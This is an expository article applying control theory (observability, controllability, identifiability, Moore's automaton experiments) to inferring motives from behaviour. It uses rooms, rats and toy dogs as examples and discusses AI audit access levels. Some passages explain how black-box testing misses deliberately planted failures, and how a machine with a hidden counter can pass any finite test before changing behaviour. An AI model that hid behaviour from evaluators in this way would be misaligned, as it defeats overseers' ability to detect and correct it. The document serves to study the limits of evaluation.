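# Inferring an agent's motives from its behaviour: observability, controllability and hidden internal states

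## What an outside observer can ask about an agent

Inferring an agent's motives from its behaviour means working out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to bring about from a record of its inputs and outputs. Biologists do this when they call a dove hungry because it works for grain. Economists do it when they infer preferences from purchases, and engineers do it when they test a language model and wonder whether its polite answers serve some other end. They all see the behaviour but not the motive, and suppose that something inside the agent helps to explain what it does.

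Control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering machines, has had exact terms for part of this problem since the early 1960s. Many of them come from the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) how much of a system's interior an experimenter can reconstruct from records made outside it. His mathematics can be used to work out which internal quantities an observer could recover, though it doesn't deal with motives directly. If a motive depends on a quantity that can't be recovered, an observer can't infer that motive from the records, however long they run.

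### Inputs, states and outputs

Suppose a room has a heater, a thermometer and a thermostat set to manual, so that an observer works the heater by hand. An input is anything the observer can apply to the system, in this case heat. An output is anything the observer can record from it, in this case the thermometer reading. The state consists of the internal quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what the system will do next. Kalman took the idea from Newtonian mechanics, where the present positions and momenta of particles, plus the future forces on them, determine all their later motion, regardless of how they got there. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, describe the state as the system's memory, meaning that the past affects the future only through it.

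Two equations cover every linear system whose rules stay the same over time, "linear" meaning that effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

At time step t, x(t) is the state, written as a list of numbers, u(t) is the input, and y(t) is the output. A, B and C are fixed matrices (tables of numbers). A gives the next state from the present one if the observer does nothing, B gives the effect of the input on the state, and C gives the mixture of state variables that reaches the observer's instruments.

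For the room, let a step last ten minutes and measure temperatures in degrees above the outdoor air. The state has two entries, the temperature of the air, x₁, and the temperature of the walls, x₂. Suppose they change like this:

x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₁(t) + 0.9x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The air loses some heat outdoors and exchanges some with the walls, so the entries of A are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The heater warms only the air, and the thermometer measures only the air, so B and C each have a one for the air and a zero for the walls.

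The walls have no sensor, but an observer who knows these equations can calculate their temperature from two successive readings. Rearranging the first line gives x₂(0) = [y(1) − 0.8y(0) − u(0)] / 0.1. With the heater off, readings of 10 and then 9 mean the walls were at 10 degrees, while readings of 10 and then 8.5 mean they were at 5.

### What the observer can recover, and what the observer can move

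The wall temperature is observable, which means that an observer with a correct model of the system can recover it from the recorded inputs and outputs. A state can therefore be observable even if nobody measures it directly. People often call a state "hidden" without saying whether it is unmeasured or unobservable.

A register inside the heater's casing that totals the heat supplied, counting any cooling as negative, would be unobservable if nothing in the room depended on it and no display showed it. The observer could work out how much the register had changed since the experiment began by adding up the inputs, but could never learn its starting value. Two rooms that differ only in that value are indistinguishable because they give the same outputs under every input the observer can apply. Gilbert (1963) stated the general point for linear systems, that unobservable coordinates do not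 show up in the output.

A quantity is controllable if, for any value the observer picks, some choice of inputs moves the quantity to that value. The register is controllable, provided the heater can cool as well as heat, even though an outside observer can't read it. A quantity can also be observable but not controllable. If the observer doesn't know the outdoor temperature and treats it as another state variable, steady over the half hour, they can work out both it and the wall temperature from three readings, but no heater setting changes the outdoor temperature. Kalman divided the state of a linear system into four parts, according to whether each part is controllable and whether it is observable.

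All these terms are relative to an observer. Soldering a wire to the register makes it observable while changing nothing about the room except C. A passer-by who can see the thermometer through the window but doesn't know when the heater ran cannot do the wall calculation, because it requires u(0). Kalman noted that in a linear system, controllability depends only on how the inputs enter and observability only on how the outputs form, so two observers can differ in one respect and agree in the other. Hermann and Krener warn that when a model contains states that no experiment can separate, the modeller may have left out a real input or output.

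A nonlinear system can be harder to observe than a linear one. In a linear system, a known input has the same effect on the output whatever the state, so the observer can subtract that effect, and if one input distinguishes two states, every input does. In a nonlinear system, the observer may need a particular input to distinguish two states, and sometimes no input works. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, the state is a position along a line and the outputs are its sine and cosine, like a clock hand that shows its angle but not how many times it has gone round. The observer can immediately tell neighbouring positions apart but can never distinguish positions a full turn apart.

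### What kind of system it is

The wall calculation used the numbers in A. An observer who doesn't know them has a harder job, which engineers call identification. The observer has to find equations that reproduce the record and then ask, as Kalman did, which of the possibly very many such sets of equations belongs to the actual system. A feature of that system, such as a number in A or an agent's goal, is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely.

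An observer's records often fit more than one model of the hidden state. One model of a room might set the influence of the walls on the air at 0.1 and the influence of the air on the walls at 0.1. A second model halves the first influence to 0.05, doubles the second to 0.2, and doubles the number that stands for wall temperature. Both models produce exactly the same thermometer readings, so an observer with only the readings cannot tell whether the walls are at 5 degrees or 10. The observer can choose between the models by also knowing that walls left long enough beside air at a steady temperature end up matching it, because only one of the models behaves that way.

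The same thing happens in medicine. Villaverde (2018), in *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems*, analyses a model of blood sugar whose state variables are glucose, insulin, and the mass of the pancreatic cells that secrete insulin. Suppose a physician measures glucose and cell mass. One unknown parameter sets how fast the cells secrete insulin, and another sets how strongly insulin clears glucose. Doubling the first and halving the second leaves both measured curves unchanged, so the data determine only the product of the two parameters, and the insulin level is unobservable. More frequent blood samples or a longer study would not help. The physician has to measure insulin itself or learn one of the two parameters some other way. The definitions in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026)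 treat parameters and states together and allow that a combination may be recoverable when its members are not.

An observer can sometimes infer a system's state without being able to determine all its parameters, though. Villaverde replaces one identifiable parameter with the sum of two new ones. No data can determine the two values separately, but the insulin level remains observable. An observer may therefore know an agent's present condition quite well while several accounts of how it is built remain possible.

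Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour, because the same action can result from different combinations of goals and beliefs. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may not mind getting wet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with animals an observer can usually guess the drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating) and reason from there to what the animal believes. With a language model, a program trained to produce text, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and has only behaviour to infer them from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent which keeps missing a target may lack the ability to hit it, so failure is weak evidence about whether it was trying. Behaviour still provides some evidence. Bellot, Richens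 and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of its world, and derive bounds on what it will do in environments where nobody has watched it, although these bounds don't give a unique prediction.

### Three questions, and a thermostat that answers one of them

People who ask what an agent "really wants" are usually asking several questions at once. One is about the agent's current state, such as whether a dove is hungry this morning, and this is a question of observability. Another is about what kind of system the agent is, such as how the dove turns a lack of food into pecking on any morning, and this is a question of identifiability. The border between the two is partly the modeller's choice, because a parameter can be treated as a state variable that never changes, as Villaverde does. The last is a question of interpretation,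 which is whether a given internal quantity should be called a motive.

Suppose someone switches the thermostat from manual back to automatic and covers the dial. The observer sees the heater come on whenever the reading falls just below 20 °C and go off when it rises just above. Anyone who knows how thermostats work can conclude that the setting is 20 °C, which answers the question about the state to within a fraction of a degree.

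Whether a thermostat has a motive depends on how we define the word. If a goal is an outcome that an agent organises its behaviour to bring about, we can test for one by opening a window and seeing whether the heater makes up the lost heat. It does, so on a modest reading of that definition, 20 °C is the thermostat's goal. The setting also counts under the ethologist David McFarland's definition of motivational state, which is the part of an agent's total state that determines its behaviour. Someone who reserves "motive" for creatures with beliefs about how to get what they want would disagree, and would point out that the thermostat works by a strip of metal that bends as it cools and closes a switch. Both sides accept every temperature reading, so another week of readings would not settle the disagreement.

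*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) generalises this point, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that behavioural measures depend on what the investigator already assumes an agent and a goal to be, and that searches inside the system depend on how the investigator interprets its internal states. Both do depend on the investigator in this way, but the conclusion seems too strong. If an observer states a definition before looking, whether the system meets it is an empirical question, as in the open window example, and others can reject the definition without disputing the result. The argument does rule out inferring a motive directly from a recovered internal state without such a definition.

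### Watching, intervening and looking inside

How well an observer can answer these questions depends on what the observer may do. In summer, with the room at 25 °C, a thermostat set to 15 and one set to 20 both leave the heater off. Someone who only watches will see the same behaviour from both for months. Someone who may also intervene can hold an ice pack to the sensor, listen for the click, and find the setting in about a minute. Someone who may look inside can lift the cover and read the setting from the dial.

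Writers on AI classify observers by their access to a system, and these categories do not match neatly with the distinction between watching and intervening. Black-box access means access to inputs and outputs only, but it still allows the observer to intervene. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that an auditor with black-box access chooses the inputs, and so can see how the system behaves in situations that have not yet come up. Internal access adds the inside of the system: neural recordings in an animal, or, in an artificial neural network, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values computed for a particular input). An observer with internal access may also be able to change the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes in full "white-box" access the freedom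 to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the model never showed in use.

"Grey-box" access lies between the two, but sources define it differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each output, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it in much the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, the prompts in force and records of the tools an AI agent has used, with no view of the weights. An investigator with this second kind of access could read a hidden instruction that one with only a limited view of the internals might have to infer.

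Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. In the heated-room example, the observer would learn about A, B and C from this access, but not about the present x and y. This helps the observer in the same way that knowing one of the two parameters helps the physician.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations of AI systems. Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it. Testers who can only send queries cannot study a system's parts separately, such as a filter that screens the model's outputs. Their choice of queries can skew the result, and the explanations they build from queries alone are often unreliable. A model also accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction,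 chosen by guesswork, so they miss rare failures and deliberately planted ones. This limit differs from Gilbert's, because a tester who has missed the revealing question could still find it with more time or better luck, whereas no question would reveal the heater's register. Both cases produce the same uneventful test report, even though more questions could help only in the first.

### Whose control, and whose view

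Controllability, as used so far, is an outsider's power over the agent, which is separate from the agent's power over its world. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a householder can control the thermostat with its dial. No one can control a burglar alarm through a dead keypad, but the alarm may still be able to wake the street.

"Partial observability" also has two meanings that need to be kept apart. In much of the literature on decision-making, it means that an agent has to choose its actions without a full view of its surroundings, like a poker player who cannot see the other hands. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. When an observer is trying to infer motives, the phrase means that the observer has only a partial view of the agent, as a spectator at the table cannot see what the player is thinking. Both conditions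 can hold at once, and a spectator who forgets that the player couldn't see the winning hand may then conclude from an honest mistake that the player wanted to lose.

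## A linear system split into four parts

An observer can rewrite the equations of any linear system so that its state variables fall into four groups, according to whether they are controllable and whether they are observable. Kalman called this the canonical structure theorem. He also proved that a system's response to inputs depends only on the variables that are both controllable and observable. An experimenter who studies an agent only by provoking it and recording the reaction will therefore learn nothing about the other three groups.

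### Four drives in a rat

Suppose a caged rat can press a lever for milk. Each hour an experimenter withholds some of the rat's food and counts the presses. The rat has four drives: hunger (x₁), an urge to hoard food (x₂), thirst (x₃) and an urge to build a nest (x₄). Each number is a departure from the usual level, so it can be negative, and y is the number of presses above the usual rate. The figures are invented:

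x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + u(t)

x₃(t+1) = 0.9x₃(t)

x₄(t+1) = 0.7x₄(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₃(t)

In the notation of the heated room, A is diagonal with entries 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, B = (1, 1, 0, 0) and C = (1, 0, 1, 0). Withholding a unit of food raises hunger and the urge to hoard by one unit each. Hunger and thirst both make the rat press, because milk relieves both. Somebody else looks after the water bottle, so the experimenter can't change the rat's thirst. The urges to hoard and build don't show in the rat's behaviour, because the cage contains nothing to hoard or build with.

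Each of the four drives falls into a different group. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, showed how to read the groups directly from B and C when each variable changes independently and at its own rate. The input cannot move a variable whose entry in B is zero, and the output does not reveal a variable whose entry in C is zero.

| Drive | Share left after an hour | Can the experimenter move it? | Does it show in the lever presses? |
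|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Hoarding | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Thirst | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Nest-building | 0.7 | no | no |

Few systems come already separated like this. Kalman's own example also has four variables, one in each group, but he wrote it in coordinates that mix the groups together. The output is −5x₁ − 8x₂ + x₃ + 5x₄, so all four variables appear to matter. For such cases he gave two tests that work in any coordinates.

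### The two rank tests

The test for controllability asks which states the inputs can reach. If every drive starts at its usual level, the state after four hours is Bu(3) + ABu(2) + A²Bu(1) + A³Bu(0). The experimenter can therefore reach only combinations of the columns B, AB, A²B and A³B. Side by side, those columns form a matrix with one row for each drive:

hunger: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125

hoarding: 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512

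thirst: 0, 0, 0, 0

nest-building: 0, 0, 0, 0

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 2, so the controllable part of the rat has two dimensions.

Because the rank is 2, the experimenter can set hunger and hoarding separately. Withholding food raises both by the same amount, but they fade at different rates. Withholding 10 units in the first hour and giving 5 extra units in the second leaves hunger at 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 and hoarding at 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3. If thirst is at its usual level, the lever count jumps to 10 above normal, then returns to normal and stays there. The experimenter has given the rat an urge to hoard that cannot be detected from any later lever count.

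The test for observability works on the outputs. With no food withheld, the successive readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and CA³x(0), so the matrix to examine has C, CA, CA² and CA³ as its rows:

C: 1, 0, 1, 0

CA: 0.5, 0, 0.9, 0

CA²: 0.25, 0, 0.81, 0

CA³: 0.125, 0, 0.729, 0

This matrix also has rank 2, so two readings are enough to recover both observable drives. If the lever readings are 5 and then 3.7, starting thirst was (3.7 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.4 = 3 and starting hunger was 5 − 3 = 2. The columns for hoarding and nest-building are all zeros, so the readings are consistent with any starting values for those drives.

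Both tests stop at four terms because the rat has four state variables. The Cayley–Hamilton theorem guarantees that A⁴ and every higher power of A are combinations of the lower ones, so a fifth term would add nothing. Lall's *Observability and state estimation* states that if a record of any length determines the starting state, then the first n readings do, where n is the number of state variables. With perfect measurements, an observer therefore learns nothing more about the rat's starting drives by watching this lever for longer than four hours.

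The size of each group depends on how much the two controllable dimensions overlap with the two observable ones, which the two ranks alone do not determine. Multiplying the observability matrix by the controllability matrix gives a product whose rank is the number of dimensions that are both controllable and observable. Each row of this product is half the row above, so its rank is 1 and exactly one dimension is both. Of the other three, one is only controllable, one is only observable, and one is neither.

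### Why the response depends on one group

No drive in this rat affects another, but Kalman's theorem also covers systems whose parts interact, though only some influences between the groups are possible. Hunger could strengthen hoarding, and thirst could strengthen any of the other drives, without changing which group each belongs to. Hoarding could not strengthen hunger, because it would then affect the lever through hunger and become observable. If a tenth of the hoarding urge fed into hunger each hour, the rank of the observability matrix would rise from 2 to 3.

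Under those rules, every path from the input (the food supply) to the output (the lever) runs through hunger alone. Withholding food also affects hoarding, but no path leads from hoarding to the lever. Thirst affects the lever, but no path leads from the food supply to thirst.

An experimenter can measure this response by withholding one unit of food, once, from a rat whose drives are all at their usual levels. The lever count rises by 1 an hour later, then by 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Engineers often pack such a sequence into a single expression called the transfer function, in which dividing by z stands for a delay of one step. The general formula is C(zI − A)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. For the rat it has one term for each drive, and the top of each fraction is the drive's entry in C times its entry in B:

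(1 × 1)/(z − 0.5) + (0 × 1)/(z − 0.8) + (1 × 0)/(z − 0.9) + (0 × 0)/(z − 0.7) = 1/(z − 0.5)

Of the four rates of fading, only hunger's appears in the transfer function. Changing any of the other three (0.8, 0.9 and 0.7) would leave the function unchanged.

A model with a single variable, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and y(t) = x(t), gives exactly the same response as the model with four. Engineers call the smallest model that reproduces a response a minimal realization. Lecture notes from Stanford University prove, using the same product of the two matrices, that a model is minimal if all its variables are controllable and observable. If the model were smaller, the product's rank would be too low.

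The rat may still have more than one drive. A minimal realization gives the fewest state variables that could produce the response, and the real system may have any number more. Gilbert gives a transfer function with two inputs and two outputs that needs at least three state variables, though at first it appears to need only two. He also draws a system with five state variables that produces the same transfer function.

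The opposite mistake is to treat surplus variables in a model as facts about the agent. Kalman made this point about analog computers, on which engineers of his day simulated a response by wiring up circuits. If they used more circuits than necessary, the behaviour of the extra ones depended on how they had derived their equations, not on the response they were simulating. Similarly, a psychologist who explains the food experiment with six drives has chosen five of them for reasons other than the response to food. Those reasons may be good ones, such as anatomy.

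### Thirst shows in the record but not in the response

The full formula for the lever count has a term for the starting value of each visible drive, followed by the effect of the inputs:

y(t) = 0.5ᵗx₁(0) + 0.9ᵗx₃(0) + [u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + … + 0.5ᵗ⁻¹u(0)]

If no food is withheld, the count for the rat that began with hunger at 2 and thirst at 3 falls from 5 to 3.7, then to 2.93, and after ten hours is still about 1.05 above normal. Hunger contributes 0.002 of that and thirst contributes the rest, so the rat is still pressing the lever because it is thirsty.

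A careful experimenter could easily miss this. The usual way to measure the effect of withholding food is to compare two similar rats, one deprived of food and one not, and subtract one record from the other. If both began equally thirsty, the thirst terms cancel and only the part in square brackets is left. This works well for measuring the effect of withholding food, but it removes the main cause of the rat's behaviour from the result.

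Gilbert describes the observable but uncontrollable part of a system as adding only a disturbance to the output. That description suits an engineer who wants to steer the output, but someone inferring motives has no reason to rank a drive lower because they cannot change it. Thirst can be recovered from the raw counts, as the calculation from 5 and 3.7 showed. If the experimenter also controlled the water bottle, they would have a second input, and thirst would become controllable and appear in the transfer function.

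### Hunger and thirst, or their sum and difference

The readings so far have supported statements such as "thirst began at 3". They support them only because the model came with its variables already named. Suppose a second psychologist doesn't believe in hunger and thirst as separate drives, and describes the same rat with a general "appetite", s = x₁ + x₃, and a "bias towards food", d = x₁ − x₃. Rewriting the equations in those terms gives:

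s(t+1) = 0.7s(t) − 0.2d(t) + u(t)

d(t+1) = −0.2s(t) + 0.7d(t) + u(t)

y(t) = s(t)

A rat with hunger at 2 and thirst at 3 has s = 5 and d = −1. The new equations then predict counts of 5, 3.7 and 2.93, the same as the old ones. The two sets of equations agree for any starting values and any feeding schedule, so no experiment on the lever can support one psychologist's account over the other's.

The same is true of every linear system. If T is any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, the observer can replace the state x with Tx, A with TAT⁻¹, B with TB and C with CT⁻¹ without changing the outputs. In Kalman's result about what an experimenter can learn, too, the response determines the controllable and observable part only up to a change of coordinates.

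Some facts are the same in both descriptions. Each hour, part of the lever count halves and another part fades by a tenth. The number of dimensions in each of the four groups is also unchanged, although this is hard to see in the new equations. Withholding food now pushes on both variables, but always equally, so the experimenter cannot steer them independently, and (s − d)/2, the old thirst variable, never responds. The rank test gives 1 for this pair of variables in either set of coordinates.

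Kalman's first example shows how misleading the natural variables can be. An electrical network contains a matched inductor and capacitor, with voltage as the input and the current into the network as the output. The natural state variables are the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. The voltage acts on both, and both affect the current. But the voltage raises them equally, so it changes only their sum, while their difference affects the current but their sum does not. If the network starts at rest, the current is therefore proportional to the voltage, as in a plain resistor, and someone testing the network from outside could not tell that it stores energy.

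A psychologist who prefers hunger and thirst can still give reasons. Food relieves hunger and water relieves thirst, whereas either would change both appetite and bias. It is reasonable to require that separate motives can be satisfied separately, and under that requirement hunger and thirst are the variables that fit the data. The requirement comes from the psychologist's idea of what a motive is. If the second psychologist cares more about predicting how hard the rat will work for milk, appetite is the more convenient variable, and neither psychologist has misread the record.

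### Drives that barely show

The rank tests give a yes or no answer and assume perfect measurements. Real lever counts vary from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to the four drives. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1 press and is independent from one hour to the next. Suppose also that hoarding now affects the lever with a weight of 0.01, so that C = (1, 0.01, 1, 0). The observability matrix then has rank 3, just as it would if the weight were 1, but in practice the observer can infer little more about hoarding than if the weight were 0.

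In the easiest case, the hoarding urge stays constant and the other drives are all at known levels. After subtracting what is known, each reading is 0.01 times the urge, plus noise. The observer averages N readings and divides by 0.01 to estimate the urge, with a standard error of 100/√N. If the urge is at 1, the standard error must be 0.5 for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. This takes 40,000 readings. At one reading an hour, the study would last more than four and a half years, and few rats live that long.

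Even that assumes the observer knows exactly how often the rat usually presses. An error of 0.01 presses in that baseline would look the same as a hoarding urge of 1, and more readings would not separate the two.

If the urge fades, patience stops helping. With hoarding's original factor of 0.8, the reading at hour t contains 0.01 × 0.8ᵗ times the starting urge. The precision of the best estimate depends on the sum of the squares of those weights:

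0.0001 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) = 0.0001/0.36

The standard error is one over the square root of the sum so far. It is 100 after one reading, a little over 60 after ten, and would approach 60 with an infinite number of readings. An observer could therefore be confident that this rat began the day with any urge to hoard only if the urge was at least about 120. For comparison, withholding a unit of food raises the urge by 1.

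Lall gives the general rule that if every part of a system fades with time, even an endless record cannot determine the starting state exactly, because the starting state's effect on the record fades too. The observer's estimate of the present state does keep improving. After twenty hours the standard error for the current hoarding urge is below 1, but the urge itself has shrunk in the same proportion, so the smaller error is little help in explaining why the rat did what it did that morning.

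Stronger inputs do not help with this problem either, because subtracting their known effect leaves the same small effect of the starting state in the same noise. They can, however, show whether hoarding influences the lever at all. A scaled-up version of the earlier feeding schedule could bring hoarding to 100 with hunger back at zero. If the rat still behaved linearly at such extremes, the lever count would rise by one press. A few repetitions would make that effect plain, but the observer could still have almost no idea how strong the urge to hoard was on a given day.

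The same arithmetic applies to the drives that show clearly. For several variables at once, the sum of squared weights becomes a matrix called the observability Gramian, and its inverse gives the errors. For the original rat, with hoarding invisible again and noise of 1 press, the standard error cannot fall below about 1.19 for starting hunger and about 0.60 for starting thirst, however long the record. With hunger at 2 and thirst at 3, an observer could be confident about the thirst but not the hunger. Thirst is easier to measure because it lasts longer, even though the experimenter can't influence it.

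Precision also depends on which combination of states the observer wants to estimate. In this rat, the lowest possible standard error is 0.89 for the sum of hunger and thirst and 1.66 for their difference, so an observer can estimate how much it wants milk more precisely than how much hungrier than thirsty it is. Engineers have proposed many measures of how observable a system is, several based on the Gramian. According to *Empirical Individual State Observability* (2023), there were still no established methods for quantifying the observability of a single state variable, although someone asking about one motive usually needs such a measure.

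### Why a motive cannot be hidden from everyone

A state might never affect anything anyone could record about an agent, whatever happens to the agent and however long anyone watches. Two rats that differed only in such a state would do the same things all their lives. The state could not explain why one rat pressed a lever, because the other pressed it too, and it would not be a motive under McFarland's definition.

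If a completely paralysed person longs to shout, the longing is hidden from an observer who only watches them lie still. But it would affect what the person did if the paralysis lifted, and it may already affect a recording of brain activity. A longing that would make no difference even if the paralysis lifted might matter for other reasons, but it would not help explain or predict what the person does.

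The argument shows that a motive must make some difference somewhere, but not that an observer can tell one motive from another. Suppose hunger and thirst both faded by a tenth each hour. Both would still make the rat press the lever, but the number of presses would depend only on their sum, so a rat with hunger at 4 and thirst at 1 would press as often as one with hunger at 1 and thirst at 4. Neither drive would be observable, although both would help cause the behaviour. A second lever that gave only water would let an observer tell them apart.

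So it is reasonable to ask where a suspected hidden motive would show. The rat's urges to hoard and build nests are hidden only from an observer who just counts lever presses. If the observer also puts straw in the cage and films it, the nest-building urge has its own output, as the heater's register does once someone has soldered a wire to it.

The timing of the measurements can also hide a state. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese describe a particle that swings back and forth while an observer records its position at regular intervals. If the interval is half the time of a full cycle, each reading has the same size as the last and the opposite sign, and the record contains no information about the particle's velocity. Measuring more often reveals the velocity. An observer who checked on an animal every twelve hours could miss part of a daily rhythm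 in the same way.

Other hidden states go unnoticed until they grow large. Kalman describes a simulation on an analog computer with an unobservable part that is unstable, so small disturbances in it keep growing. Nobody notices while the computer behaves linearly, but eventually the signals exceed its range and it stops working. Suppose the rat's hoarding urge grew by a fifth each hour instead of fading. The transfer function would still be 1/(z − 0.5), and the lever counts would match those of a normal rat. But an urge that began at 0.01 would exceed 90 after fifty hours, and long before then a real rat might abandon the lever to hunt for something to hoard. Gilbert similarly warns that when hidden variables become large, interactions left out of the linear model may start to matter.

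The rat that abandons its lever is no longer a linear system. Powel (2016) notes in *Noise-Enabled Observability of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Using the Empirical Observability Gramian* that the choice of input can affect what is observable in a nonlinear system. For example, a drive might show only after a particular sound or smell, and an observer who never supplied that input could record the animal for years without seeing any sign of the drive.

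## Machines that hide a state until the right input arrives

Machines that step between a small number of states are the easiest examples of how revealing a state can depend on one particular input. The mathematician Edward Moore studied such machines through thought experiments in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). In a linear system, every input is equally good at separating two states, but Moore showed that in a finite machine, an input that separates one pair of states can make another pair impossible to separate afterwards.

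### A toy dog with four states

Suppose an electronic toy dog is always in one of four states, and a child can pat it or whistle to it. An observer has the manufacturer's table and wants to know which state the dog is in when the test begins.

| State | Sound | Next state after a pat | Next state after a whistle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | silent | playful | wary |
| Playful | silent | barking | wary |
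| Wary | silent | barking | barking |
| Barking | bark | resting | resting |

Any two of these states can be told apart by a test. A barking dog can be identified without any input. A pat separates resting from playful, because of the two only the playful dog barks. A whistle separates playful from wary, because of the two only the wary dog barks. Either input separates resting from wary.

Now suppose the dog is playful. If the observer pats it, it barks, but a wary dog would have barked too. Both dogs would then be in the same state, so no later input could distinguish them. If the observer whistles instead, the dog stays silent, as a resting dog would, and both would then be wary. The observer has to start with one input or the other, and so can never establish that this dog was playful. A resting or wary dog can be identified if the observer happens to choose the right input first. Silence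 after a pat proves that the dog was resting, and a bark after a whistle proves that it was wary.

Moore proved that there are machines like this, in which any two states can be told apart by some test but no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring an electron's position disturbs its velocity and vice versa. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) summarises the research that followed Moore as showing that an automaton's initial state cannot be determined. That is too broad, since a toy dog with a different sound for each state would reveal its state immediately.

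An observer with the table can check in advance whether a machine has this problem. Yannakakis (2006) gives a method whose running time grows no faster than dn log n for a machine with n states and d inputs. If a successful strategy exists, the number of inputs it needs grows no faster than n². This assumes the observer chooses each input after seeing the previous output. An observer who has to choose the whole sequence beforehand may need exponentially many inputs.

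The dog's present state is easier to find than its past one. If a silent dog barks when patted, it is now in the barking state, and if it stays silent, it is now playful. Moore proved that if every two of a machine's n states can be distinguished, some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs reveals the state the machine ends up in. So the observer can know what the dog will do next without knowing whether it was playful or wary before the pat.

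A second dog in the same state would solve the problem. The observer pats one dog and whistles to the other. If both stay silent, they were resting; if both bark, they were wary; and if only the patted dog barks, they were playful. Moore called this a multiple experiment. An observer can't duplicate a live animal in its present mood, but can run both tests on a program by saving its state and restoring it before the second test.

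### States that no test can separate

Suppose the engineers' drawings show five states because they include two kinds of barking. Joyful barking follows the playful state and alarmed barking follows the wary state, but the two sound identical, and both lead to the resting state whatever the child does.

Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. This is indistinguishability for finite machines, and mathematicians usually name it after John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Calude and his co-authors extend it to machines with no fixed starting state. They show that comparing only the last output of every run gives the same equivalence as comparing all the outputs, since every output in a run is the last output of some shorter run.

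To find the equivalent states, an engineer first groups states by their output. If some input sends two members of a group into different groups, the engineer separates them, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. For the five-state dog, the first groups are three silent states and two barking states. A pat separates resting from the other silent states, and a whistle separates playful from wary. The two barking states stay together because both always lead to resting.

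Each round of splitting adds at least one group, so a machine with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds. Any two distinguishable states can therefore be told apart by some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs. This resembles the rule that n readings are enough for a linear system with n variables, except that here the observer must also find the right sequence.

The engineer can now merge each group into a single state, because equivalent states have the same output and the same input always takes them to equivalent states. For the dog, merging gives back the original four-state table. Calude and colleagues prove that the merged machine is the smallest with this behaviour, and that any other machine of the same size and behaviour differs from it only in the names of its states.

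This result is firmer than the linear one, where the lever counts fitted a description in terms of hunger and thirst as well as one in terms of appetite and bias. Everyone who knows the dog's behaviour completely will draw the same four states with the same arrows between them. The ambiguity returns if they try to break the states into separate features. One psychologist might describe the dog by whether it is trusting (resting or playful) and whether it is lively (playful or barking). Another might replace "lively" with "ready to bark at a pat" (playful or wary). Either pair of features distinguishes all four states.

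As with the rat's drives, the smallest machine need not match the real one. Calude and colleagues describe two ten-state machines that can reproduce all of each other's outputs, but their states cannot be paired so that the steps between them also match. The toy dog may contain separate circuits for joyful and alarmed barking, which an engineer could find with a voltmeter.

### Another machine that fits the record

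So far the observer has had the machine's table. Another of Moore's theorems applies when the observer doesn't have it. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same record. The two machines are not equivalent, because some further experiment would distinguish them. The theorem holds even if the observer has several copies of the machine.

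The manufacturer could build the other machine by adding a counter to the dog. The dog follows the table for the first million pats and whistles, then barks for ever. An observer who stops after 999,999 gets the same record an ordinary dog would give. A longer experiment wouldn't guarantee detection, because the manufacturer could use a larger counter. Testing copies of the dog doesn't help either, because the counter only has to outlast the longest test on any of them.

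But counting to a million requires about a million states, so an observer who knows that the machine is small can rule out such a counter. Suppose the observer suspects that a machine is the four-state dog, and knows that it has no more than ten states. They can combine the two tables into a single machine with at most fourteen states. By the argument about splitting groups, any two of those states that can be told apart at all can be told apart by some sequence of at most thirteen inputs.

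Two possible inputs give 2¹³ = 8,192 sequences of length 13. If the observer can reset the machine to the same starting state each time, they can try every sequence in 106,496 pats and whistles. If all the outputs match what the table predicts for a resting dog, the machine will behave like that dog from its reset state for any sequence of inputs, however long.

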